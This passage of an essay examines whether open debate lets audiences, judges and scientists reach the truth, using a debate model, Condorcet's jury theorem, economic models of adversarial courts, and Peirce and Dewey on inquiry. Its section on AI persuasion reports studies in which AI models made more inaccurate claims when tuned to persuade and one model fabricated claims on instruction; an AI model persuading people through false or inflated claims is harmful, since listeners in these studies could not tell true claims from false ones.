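A simple model shows how much Mill's defence requires of the bystander. A true side and a false side argue before an audience, which agrees with whichever argues better. The true side has an advantage of 1, because its evidence is easier to find and its claims are harder to refute. Let *D* be the skill of the true side's speaker minus that of the false side's. *D* varies between debates along a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. The true side wins whenever 1 + *D* is greater than zero, which has probability Φ(1/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

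When *s* is 1, the side that is right wins 84% of the time. When *s* is 3, so that skill varies a great deal compared with the advantage of being right, that side wins only 63% of the time. It still wins more often than it loses, however large the spread, because the more skilled debater is equally likely to be on either side.

The result changes if the false side can afford better speakers in every debate. If this gives it a steady skill advantage of 2, the true side is behind by 1 on average, and its chance of winning is Φ(−1/*s*), which is 16% when *s* is 1. A larger spread helps the true side here, because it wins only when chance variation overcomes its average deficit, but even at *s* = 3 it wins only 37% of the time.

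More debate reduces the effect of luck, which helps the side with the larger total advantage, not necessarily the true side. If the audience hears nine debates, with fresh speakers each time, and judges by average performance, the spread falls from 3 to 1. When neither side has a steady advantage in skill, the true side's chance of winning rises from 63% to 84%. When the false side has its steady advantage of 2, the true side's chance falls from 37% to 16%.

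The model also assumes that one of the two sides is right. When both are wrong, the audience will pick whichever wrong view is argued better. For many normative claims, such as whose needs should come first, people disagree about whether there is a true side.

### Condorcet and the size of the audience

A large audience might do better than a single listener. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet had great faith in the public, and Schmitt cites his belief that a single free newspaper would bring down the most powerful tyrant. In 1785 Condorcet published a result, now called the jury theorem, that has lasted better than this belief.

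Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so its probability of being right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each voter is right 55% of the time, this comes to about 57%. With 101 voters the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it is right more than 99.9% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out and the small tendency towards the right answer remains.

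A small tendency towards the wrong answer grows in the same way. If each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

The theorem weakens the force of Mill's remark about the ninety-nine people in a hundred who cannot judge. Imagine 40,000 voters, of whom 400 know the right answer and the rest toss a coin. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the 400 usually decide the vote, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a slogan makes each ignorant voter right 49% of the time instead of 50%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Ignorance therefore does little harm unless something pushes people's errors in the same direction.

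Public debate can lead voters to make the same mistakes, because everyone hears the same speakers. Suppose the true side argues better in 84% of debates, as in the model with *s* = 1, and that each voter is right 55% of the time when it does and 45% of the time when it does not. A group of 101 voters will then choose correctly about 73% of the time. A million voters will do so about 84% of the time, and adding more will not help, because the majority in a group that large is almost always wrong when the true side argues worse. A million independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 53%, would almost never choose wrongly.

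Voters still have reason to follow debates, which may be their only source of information, but a debate has to improve their judgement enough to make up for leading them into the same errors. Voters who hear several separate debates, or who check claims against what they see at work and in their neighbourhood, keep some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

### Does persuasion follow accuracy?

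Mill's bystander is useful only if accurate arguments persuade better than inaccurate ones. Researchers can now study this on a large scale by having AI models hold thousands of persuasive conversations and checking what the models said.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, while an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points.

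This supports Mill less than it seems to, because the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, examined 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

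The models' false claims do not seem to have made them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training that raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points did not make the models more persuasive either. In terms of the audience model, accuracy seems to have given a speaker an advantage close to zero. Models were more persuasive when they made many claims, and a model that makes many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

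In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points in text conversations, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. After the researchers coached 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, the AI still won by 4.1 points. The gap closed completely only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

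The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and the feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The listeners here could inspect the reasons they were given, but apparently few could do so well enough to notice what was false.

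If only one party has a fast and fluent AI, that party has the kind of steady advantage that makes the truth lose in the audience model. The advantage cancels out if both parties have one, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Most of the issues in these experiments were questions of policy, so the researchers could check the claims but could not say which position was true. More importantly, each listener heard only one advocate, which makes the experiments an unfair test of Mill, who relied on an opponent to point out false claims. Experiments in which two AI advocates argue before a judge directly test whether an opponent provides this protection.

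The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on listeners had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. Outside paid experiments, there may be little effect to begin with. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was changing minds on a large scale in the real world and found none.

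A field experiment suggests that open argument can change minds more than hidden argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of quiet argument.

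Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. A political party with a good case cannot force people to listen either. Mill wrote that "there is always hope when people are forced to listen to both sides", but voters can usually choose not to listen.

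## When opposed advocates reveal the facts to a judge

A judge, unlike a voter, has to hear both sides, and courts punish people who forge documents or lie under oath. This makes courts a favourable place to test Mill's hope that a bystander can learn from people who only want to win. Since the 1980s, economists have used mathematical models to work out when a judge can learn from such people and when a neutral investigator would do better.

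In an adversarial procedure the opposed sides gather and present the evidence, while in an inquisitorial procedure a neutral decision-maker gathers it. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes how each treats witnesses. An inquisitorial judge works from a file that summarises what the witnesses may know, lets each one tell the story, and then asks most of the questions. In an adversarial trial each side calls its own witnesses, often after hearing their testimony in the lawyer's office, and the opponent then tries to undermine that testimony. Actual systems mix the two. Parisi (2002) notes in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* that judges in continental Europe may look for evidence themselves but still depend heavily on what the parties bring them.

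### Evidence that a side can hide but not forge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed evidence is verifiable, meaning a side can withhold it but not forge it.

Suppose a company has run ten trials of a medicine, with seven favourable results and three unfavourable ones. It wants a regulator to approve the medicine, so it shows only the seven. A regulator who takes this at face value sees no evidence against the medicine. Now suppose a rival company knows all ten results and wants the regulator to refuse approval. It shows the other three, so the regulator sees all the evidence. Neither company had to intend to inform the regulator, and the regulator didn't have to be clever, because each company wanted to show whatever the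 other hid.

A clever regulator might not need the rival. If it knows that the company ran ten trials, it can assume that any missing result is unfavourable, since the company would have shown a favourable one. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the judge reasons this way and knows enough about the evidence and what the parties want.

Few people seem to reason this way. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) gave laboratory subjects information that was biased by what they could not observe. Anyone who understood the bias could easily correct for it, but essentially nobody did so fully. An informed opponent therefore helps judges correct for a bias that most of them would not correct for on their own.

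But the opponent has to be informed. If the rival is poor and finds only one of the three bad results, the regulator sees seven favourable results and one unfavourable, which is 88% favourable instead of 70%. If the rival can afford to examine only three of the ten trials, chosen at random, it has a 29% chance of finding nothing unfavourable. A weak opponent might even do harm if the regulator assumes that any bad results would already have come out.

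### Facts that neither side wants to show

A fact also comes out only if somebody wants it known, and rivals don't always want to expose each other's secrets more than they want to keep their own. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug works well for them, or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well.

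If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of the patients, and the cautious half buy nothing. If one company reveals its information, it wins some cautious customers, but 80% of the other patients learn that its drug will not work well for them and buy from the silent rival. Its share falls to 20% and the rival's rises to 40%. If both reveal, each sells to 34%, so two companies that colluded to maximise their joint sales would reveal everything. Without collusion, each company sells more by staying silent whatever the other does, so the patients learn nothing.

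Competition works again in this example if each company can publish information about the other's drug, because each then wants to do so. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition cannot reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want, as long as each party could reveal as much alone as all of them could together. Even then, something may go unsaid if no party gains by saying it, such as the objections to the assumption that Dewey thought both American parties shared in 1931.

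### Ten pieces of evidence against two

Even when both sides want to reveal their evidence, they rarely have equal means to find it. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against an investigator's neutrality. In their model, the adversarial judge relies on the most favourable evidence each side produces, while the inquisitorial judge uses the average of a sample.

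A simplified version shows how unequal resources can affect the result. A court has to set damages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right amount is 0.5. Each piece of evidence is a number equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The plaintiff and the defendant each collect ten pieces. The plaintiff shows only the highest, the defendant shows only the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. The highest of *n* pieces averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and the lowest averages 1/(*n* + 1). With these equal resources, the judge sees on average about 0.91 and 0.09, and the expected midpoint is 0.5 because the two sides' very misleading selections cancel out.

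If the defendant can afford only two pieces, the lower one averages 0.33. The expected midpoint is then (0.91 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.62, although the right amount is still 0.5. Nobody has lied and the judge has treated both sides alike, but the poorer side pays nearly a quarter too much. The error shrinks if both sides collect more. With a hundred pieces against the defendant's twenty, the expected midpoint is about 0.52.

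A neutral investigator who averaged ten pieces of evidence would be right on average, but would often miss by more than equally matched advocates do. With ten pieces a side, the midpoint has a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the average of ten pieces. Even the average of all twenty does slightly worse than the midpoint, because the scale has sharp ends and the extreme pieces of evidence show where its middle must be. If the evidence followed a bell curve, an extreme piece would mostly be a fluke, and the midpoint would have almost twice the standard deviation of the average of twenty. Kobayashi and Froeb also find that neither procedure is always better.

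In an earlier model, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, assume a jury that starts out prejudiced and mistakes selected evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence, so the result does not cover a defendant who cannot afford to produce any. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable, because the state controls what it spends on investigation, while an adversarial party can spend only what it has.

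### What a judge can learn from silence

Unequal access to evidence can help a judge who knows about it. The economist Hyun Song Shin showed this in a 1998 model in which two advocates may or may not have learned the facts. The adversarial procedure performed better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the plaintiff can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the defendant can prove it false 50% of the time. When neither proves anything, the judge should find for the defendant, because a plaintiff with a true claim would probably have had proof. The judge then errs only when the claim is true and the plaintiff has no proof, which happens in 5% of cases. A neutral investigator who discovers the truth 70% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in the other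 30% of cases and will be wrong in half of them, or 15% of all cases. If each party could prove its case 70% of the time, the two procedures would do equally well in this simple version.

The judge gets this benefit by putting the burden of proof on the side that should find it easier to meet. Laboratory subjects do not seem to reason this way. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the decisive facts had not come out, decision-makers did not draw the inferences that Shin's model assumes. Those in the adversarial procedure were more likely than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the money equally, and a judge who always does that learns nothing from which side stayed silent.

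Shin's result also depends on verifiable evidence. According to *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), if the parties can misreport what they know at some cost to themselves, there are always some circumstances in which the inquisitorial procedure gives the decision-maker more information.

### Do advocates look harder?

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that advocates have a better reason to search for evidence than a neutral investigator does. In their model, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, an employer cannot see how hard people search and can base their pay only on the decision that follows.

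A city might build a bridge if it gets good evidence only for it, reject the bridge if it gets good evidence only against it, and otherwise postpone the decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides then leads to the same postponement as one who does no work and finds nothing. If pay depends on the decision, both earn the same, so an investigator has little reason to look for both kinds of evidence. The city could instead hire one person to argue for the bridge and another to argue against it, and each would gain by finding evidence for their own side. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that two such advocates either produce more information or cost less than one unbiased employee. Their argument would be much weaker if the city could see how hard the investigator worked, or could pay for each verified finding.

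Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether advocates search harder. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of two friends, Adams and Zemp, who had quarrelled over gambling. Zemp had knocked Adams down and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

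The students bought facts about the case with points, each new fact costing more than the last, and chose which ones to pass on to the court. The researchers told half the students to advance one man's interests, with pay that depended partly on the verdict, and told the other half to help the judge decide as fairly and accurately as possible. They also told each student which of these roles the opposing lawyer had. Finally, they set whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

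The advocates searched harder only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought an average of 24.5 facts when they faced a neutral opponent and 27.5 when they faced another advocate, while the students who worked for the court bought 19.0 and 21.5 in the same two situations. When half or more of the facts were favourable, chance could explain the difference between the roles.

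The two groups differed far more in what they told the court. Lind and colleagues scored each presentation so that 0 meant the same mix of facts the student had found and 1 meant the greatest possible slant. Advocates averaged between 0.81 and 0.97 across conditions, and students who worked for the court averaged between 0.01 and 0.15. Advocates slanted their presentations slightly less when they faced another advocate, which the researchers had not expected.

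When only 25% of the facts favoured one side, that side's advocate bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable, and the opposing advocate bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each told the judge only the facts that favoured their own side, and none of these overlapped, about 35% of what the judge heard would support the weaker side. Two lawyers working for the court would have passed on something close to the true mix. The advocate for the weaker side finds facts that might otherwise have stayed hidden, but also makes the dispute look closer than it is.

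The experiment did not fully test the inquisitorial procedure, because nobody in it did the job of Damaska's inquisitorial judge, who reads the file and questions the witnesses directly. The students who worked for the court still acted as lawyers, choosing what a passive judge would hear. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers have no place in the ideal form of the procedure, but point out that actual inquisitorial systems use them a good deal. The results are therefore better evidence about how partisanship affects lawyers than about which kind of court to set up.

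### Arguing about what the evidence means

Often both sides have all the evidence but disagree about how to read it. When two companies want to merge, for example, opposing economists may use the same sales figures to predict different prices. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) model a trial in which each side offers an interpretation and the court picks the one that seems to fit the evidence better.

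If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, both sides propose the best one, and the court hears the truth even though each side would have preferred to say something else. A plaintiff who exaggerated at all would lose to a defendant whose claim was a little closer to the evidence, and the same is true of a defendant who exaggerated.

When a court sometimes gets the comparison wrong, each side has a reason to exaggerate, because an extreme claim might win and bring that side a better award. Froeb and colleagues work out a case with two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5, on a damages scale from 0 to 1. Under the interpretation that fits best, the damages are 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and wins 43% of the time, while the defendant claims 0.253. The average award is 0.362, slightly higher than the best-fitting figure.

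The error favours the plaintiff, whose case is weaker. Because the evidence is near the bottom of the scale, there is more room above it than below, and the plaintiff loses less credibility by exaggerating than the defendant does. The plaintiff also chooses an interpretation in which evidence of this kind varies widely and so proves little. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy and say anyone with experience of lawsuits or political campaigns will recognise it. Lind's law students also tilted the evidence towards the weaker side, but by searching harder.

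The court awards either 0.507 or 0.253, both far from the best estimate, even though the average error is only 0.013. The awards improve as evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at comparing interpretations. Courts have also tried appointing a neutral expert or having the opposing experts prepare their evidence together. Voters may be much worse than courts at comparing interpretations if they resemble the listeners in the AI persuasion experiments, who could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

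### Exaggeration and cross-examination

Witnesses can also stretch the truth. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, begin with the case where testimony is honest but costs money. Suppose the judge expects damages of $100,000 and testifying costs $10,000. A plaintiff who knows the true figure will testify only if it is at least $110,000, and a defendant only if it is at most $90,000. If neither testifies, the judge awards $100,000, which is wrong by less than $10,000, and the parties save the cost of testifying.

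Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. An expert witness, for instance, may charge more to say something further from the truth. The parties routinely exaggerate, but the judge knows by how much and subtracts it, so the award is still correct when the true figure is far enough from what the judge expected. Society loses the money the parties spend on exaggerating. A real judge would find the subtraction much harder because it requires knowing what exaggeration costs each witness.

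The inquisitorial judge in this model decides in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both. This works well when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can hear nobody, and when it matters a great deal, because the judge can insist on testimony. Between these extremes, the adversarial procedure does better because the parties testify only when the stakes justify it. But if the parties spend heavily on exaggeration and testifying otherwise costs little, the inquisitorial procedure does better regardless of how much accuracy matters. The judge can insist on hearing both sides and will then give each side's testimony less weight, so each exaggerates less.

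To expose dishonest testimony, common-law courts rely on cross-examination, in which one side questions the other side's witnesses. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he warned that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model both possibilities in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*. In their model, witnesses cannot forge evidence but may withhold some, and the cross-examiner wants them to appear to be withholding evidence whether or not they are.

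Suppose 100 plaintiffs all have evidence that looks convincing. Eighty are honest and deserve to win, and 20 are hiding something that would lose them the case. Without cross-examination, the judge believes them all and makes 20 mistakes. A skilled cross-examiner trips up 15 of the 20 who are hiding something, but also 15 of the honest ones. A plaintiff who stumbles is as likely to be honest as not, so the judge, who gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt, finds against all 30. The judge then wrongly believes 5 plaintiffs and wrongly rejects 15, which is still 20 mistakes.

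The total stays the same because the cross-examiner has no interest in asking accurate questions. They make honest witnesses stumble as often as possible, but not so often that the judge stops treating a stumble as a bad sign. Fluet and Lanzi find that this makes decisions worse overall, because plaintiffs who expect such treatment have less reason to gather evidence.

The witness's own lawyer can undo much of the damage by asking further questions afterwards. Suppose these questions restore the judge's trust in 10 of the 15 honest plaintiffs who stumbled and 3 of the 15 who were hiding something. The judge then wrongly rejects 5 plaintiffs and wrongly believes 8, making 13 mistakes in total. Plaintiffs still have less reason to gather evidence than they would without cross-examination, so the net effect depends on which of the two changes is larger. People who propose having AI models debate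 before a human judge also have to decide how many rounds of reply to allow.

Advocates may stop seeing their own side's weaknesses. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on lawyers, suggests that playing an adversarial role shifts people's interpretation of the evidence towards the side they represent. The economic models leave this out because they assume advocates always know which facts hurt them. Lind's students, who played the role only during an experiment, still estimated the mix of facts fairly well, putting it on average at 31%, 52% and 70% when it was really 25%, 50% and 75%.

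### What the judge and the advocates need

Taken together, the models set demanding conditions. For every important fact, there must be someone who knows it, or can afford to find it, and who gains by showing it. The parties must be unable to forge evidence, or the judge must know enough about their incentives to correct for what they invent. The parties also need similar resources, unless the judge knows how unequal those resources are and allows for the difference. The judge must usually be able to recognise the better of two interpretations, and witnesses need a chance to answer attacks on their honesty.

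A court can bring about some of this by ordering a company to hand over its files, paying for a poor defendant's lawyer, or jailing a witness for perjury. Nobody can do much of this for an election campaign. A candidate may hide an awkward report for years, one party may have several times the other's money, and voters rarely know what evidence they have not seen.

The models also assume that the evidence exists or that one side will pay to produce it. If nobody has counted the unemployed, two parties can disclose everything they know and still leave the public unsure how many there are.

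## How scientists settle disagreements

Finding out how many people are out of work requires counting them, and scientists have learned to organise this kind of inquiry. They still disagree, sometimes for decades and with hostility, but many of their disputes end. Geologists once fought over whether the continents move, but no group of geologists still argues that they are fixed.

### Peirce's four ways of settling a belief

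The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce taught logic at Johns Hopkins University while Dewey was a student there, and worked for many years as a scientist at the US Coast Survey. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he describes doubt as an uneasy state people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one they want to keep. He calls this struggle "inquiry", says its sole object is to settle opinion, and compares four ways of doing so.

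People can hold on to what they believe and avoid anything that might disturb it, which Peirce calls the method of tenacity. He thinks it would be pointless to call someone who does this irrational, because they aren't trying to be rational. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. The method breaks down because people live together, notice that others think differently, and eventually suspect that the others' opinions may be as good as their own.

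Under the method of authority, a state or a church fixes one opinion for everybody, teaches it to the young and punishes dissent. Peirce considers this method far more successful than the method of tenacity, since some creeds have changed too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people will always see that other countries and ages have taught something else. They realise they hold their beliefs because of where they were born, and begin to doubt them.

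People can also talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which Peirce calls the *a priori* method. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Johannes Kepler at first found it more reasonable that they should fit the regular solids. Peirce accepts that the clash of opposing opinions leads people towards more widely shared preferences. But he thinks the method makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, and that this is why philosophers have swung between material and spiritual theories since antiquity. He counts Hegel's system as an example of the method, and says that metaphysicians eventually reach the right ideas, after scientists have put them beyond doubt.

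Party politics allows all three methods. A supporter who reads only the party's newspaper relies on tenacity, a leader who expels dissenters relies on authority, and a voter who picks the more agreeable of two speeches uses the *a priori* method.

In the method of science, people let their beliefs depend on something their thinking cannot change. Peirce assumes that there are real things whose properties do not depend on anyone's opinion, and that these things affect everyone's senses in regular ways. Anyone with enough experience who reasons well enough should then reach the same conclusion. Mars's position in the sky, for example, did not depend on which theory of the spheres an astronomer found reasonable. In Peirce's slightly simplified account, Kepler tried twenty-two hypotheses about the planet's path before he found one that fitted.

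Peirce prefers science partly because it is the only one of the four methods that people can misapply by the method's own standard. If a doctrine is judged by what the state thinks, the state cannot get it wrong. But a scientist can break the rules of good investigation without noticing, and further investigation can reveal the mistake.

Aikin and Talisse discuss an objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who thought this preference contradicted Peirce's claim that people inquire only to settle their beliefs. Science keeps beliefs open to revision, so it offers less peace of mind than tenacity does. If people only want their opinions settled, the friend who warned Peirce not to read the newspaper gave good advice. Peirce can reply that tenacity gives no lasting peace to people who talk to their neighbours. But near the end of the essay he gives a different reason, that people want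 their opinions "to coincide with the fact". This reason is hard to reconcile with his claim about inquiry, but it is the better one for a public that has to act, because a relief programme planned around a comforting but false number of unemployed will still run out of money.

Peirce also says that someone in the West may conclude from conscience alone that polygamy is wrong, and then lose confidence on learning that many Hindus consider the Western treatment of women immoral. He uses the case to show how much upbringing affects moral feeling, but he does not say what would take the place of Mars in this dispute, or what observation could bring the two sides to agree.

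### Dewey's steps and the cause of ulcers

Dewey gave a fuller account in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), which defines inquiry as the controlled change of an unsettled situation into a settled one. Brown (2012), in *John Dewey's Logic of Science*, contrasts this with Peirce's account, in which inquiry starts from doubt that may exist only in one person's mind, whereas Dewey thinks the situation itself is unsettled. Dewey's example is a fire alarm in a crowded hall, where people may get out safely or be trampled. Some facts are fixed, such as the locations of the fire, the aisles and the exits. Others, such as the crowd's movement, can change but can be observed. Together these facts define the problem and suggest possible solutions.

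The dispute over stomach and duodenal ulcers went through the same steps more slowly. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, which they often traced to stress. In the 1980s two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, argued that a bacterium caused most ulcers.

The situation was unsettled before many specialists had doubts. Drugs introduced in the 1970s healed ulcers by reducing stomach acid, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. In 1979, Warren saw curved bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach. Doctors generally believed that stomach acid would kill such bacteria.

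Dewey thought that turning a difficulty like this into a definite problem took hard work, and that "a problem well-put is half-solved". Warren and Marshall asked which patients carried the bacteria. They took samples from 100 people who had come for a stomach examination and found the bacteria in 58 of them, including almost everyone with an ulcer.

They proposed that the bacteria caused the inflammation and the ulcers. Sceptics reasonably suggested that the bacteria instead settled in tissue that was already damaged. The study of 100 patients could not show which explanation was right, because the bacteria and the ulcers would appear together in either case.

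Scientists next worked out where the two ideas led to different predictions. If the bacteria caused ulcers, killing them should stop the ulcers from returning, but if they had only settled in tissue that was already damaged, killing them should make little difference.

In 1984 Marshall began the testing on himself by swallowing a culture of the bacteria. His healthy stomach became inflamed, though he did not develop an ulcer. This counted against the idea that the bacteria needed damaged tissue, but he was only one subject. In 1988 Marshall and colleagues reported on 100 patients who had both the bacteria and a duodenal ulcer. Among patients whose bacteria survived treatment, 84% of the healed ulcers came back within a year, compared with 21% among those whose bacteria were cleared. These two groups had not been formed at random, so a sceptic could still suspect that some other difference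 between them explained the result. An Austrian team addressed this in 1993 by giving all its patients an acid-reducing drug and randomly assigning them antibiotics or a placebo as well. Ulcers returned in 8% of the patients who received antibiotics and 86% of those who received the placebo. The following year, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

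The older acid theory was partly right. Acid does damage the exposed tissue, and painkillers such as aspirin cause ulcers in people without the infection. The sceptics and their opponents used the results of trials, rather than compromise, to decide which part of the theory to keep.

Dewey did not think the steps follow a set order, and Brown criticises interpreters who treat them as a recipe. In the ulcer case, Warren had seen the bacteria before anyone had a problem they were relevant to. Marshall could not grow them until the Easter holiday of 1982, when the culture plates stayed in the incubator longer than the usual two days. That accident changed how he worked and let him study the bacteria he suspected. Brown stresses that inquiry moves back and forth. Facts suggest a hypothesis, and people use the hypothesis to decide where to look for further facts, which may force them to restate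 the problem.

### A critic with other people's tools

In *Liberalism and Social Action*, Dewey says that an individual scientist has "not only the right but the duty" to criticise current theories. But the critic relies on knowledge that a whole community has built up and on methods that are nobody's private property. Even when a critic improves a method, others can use the improvement.

Warren and Marshall contradicted the textbooks using methods that other scientists had developed. Warren saw the bacteria clearly with a silver stain that pathologists had developed decades earlier to find the bacterium that causes syphilis. Marshall obtained samples through flexible endoscopes and grew the bacteria with techniques that microbiologists already used for a related group. A specialist who thought both men were wrong could stain samples from other patients and look for the bacteria.

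Such a specialist did not have to trust Warren or Marshall. *The Nature of Science*, a chapter on Dewey's educational thought, explains that for Dewey, scientists communicate their findings to attract criticism, which leads to more tests, and that this is part of the experimental method itself. The judge in the economists' models of courts is in a weaker position and can use only what the parties present. Politicians can get closer to the scientists' position when a statistical office publishes unemployment figures by a method that both parties accept. Without such a method, a party that disputes the government's figure can only ask voters to take its word.

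### How cooperative are scientists?

Scientists compete for posts, money and credit, so calling them "cooperative" is slightly misleading. Popper's phrase "friendly-hostile co-operation", from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is more accurate. He argues that scientific objectivity comes from this kind of co-operation among many scientists, not from individual scientists' attempts to be impartial. Each may be as partisan as anybody else, provided that others are free to criticise them and both sides try to state their theories in a form that observations or repeatable experiments can contradict. Popper imagines Robinson Crusoe alone on his island with laboratories and observatories, writing papers that happen to match the results of real scientists. He denies that Crusoe would be doing science, because nobody else could check the work and correct his prejudices.

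The sociologist Robert Merton described the norms behind this arrangement in 1942. One, "organised scepticism", requires scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in and to scrutinise claims by logical and empirical standards. Another, universalism, requires them to apply the same standards to a claim whoever makes it. A third makes discoveries common property, so discoverers keep only the credit. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because rivals police each other's work, not because scientists are unusually honest.

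Many scientists do not apply this scepticism to themselves. In the early 1970s Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the moon rocks brought back by the Apollo missions. They described some of their most respected colleagues as very reluctant to give up a theory, whatever the rocks showed. Many of them thought such commitment was useful, because a new idea needs someone to defend it through early difficulties. The scepticism Merton described therefore has to come from other people, who need a reason to be sceptical.

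Scientists often lack a reason to check each other's results, because they gain little credit for repeating somebody else's experiment. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Some of the repeats may have been flawed. Even so, readers had for years accepted many findings that any competent laboratory could have checked.

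In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino proposes four norms that a community must follow for its criticism to be worth anything. The community must have recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must respond to criticism, and change their views when they cannot answer it. It must have public standards that critics can appeal to. Members should also treat one another as intellectual equals, except where somebody has shown greater or lesser competence. If a community ignores these norms, its agreement may only reflect who had the power to end the discussion.

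Gastroenterologists met these norms only in part. In the 1960s John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, could not get his results into a medical journal, and the authorities fined him. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down Marshall's paper for its annual meeting. But a microbiology conference accepted it that year, and researchers in several countries soon found the bacteria in their own patients. Marshall benefited because no single body controlled every place where he could present his work.

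A parliament is an excellent place for criticism, so it does well on Longino's first norm. But it does badly on her second, because a party that cannot answer an objection does not have to change its position and may repeat the refuted claim at the next election if voters still like it.

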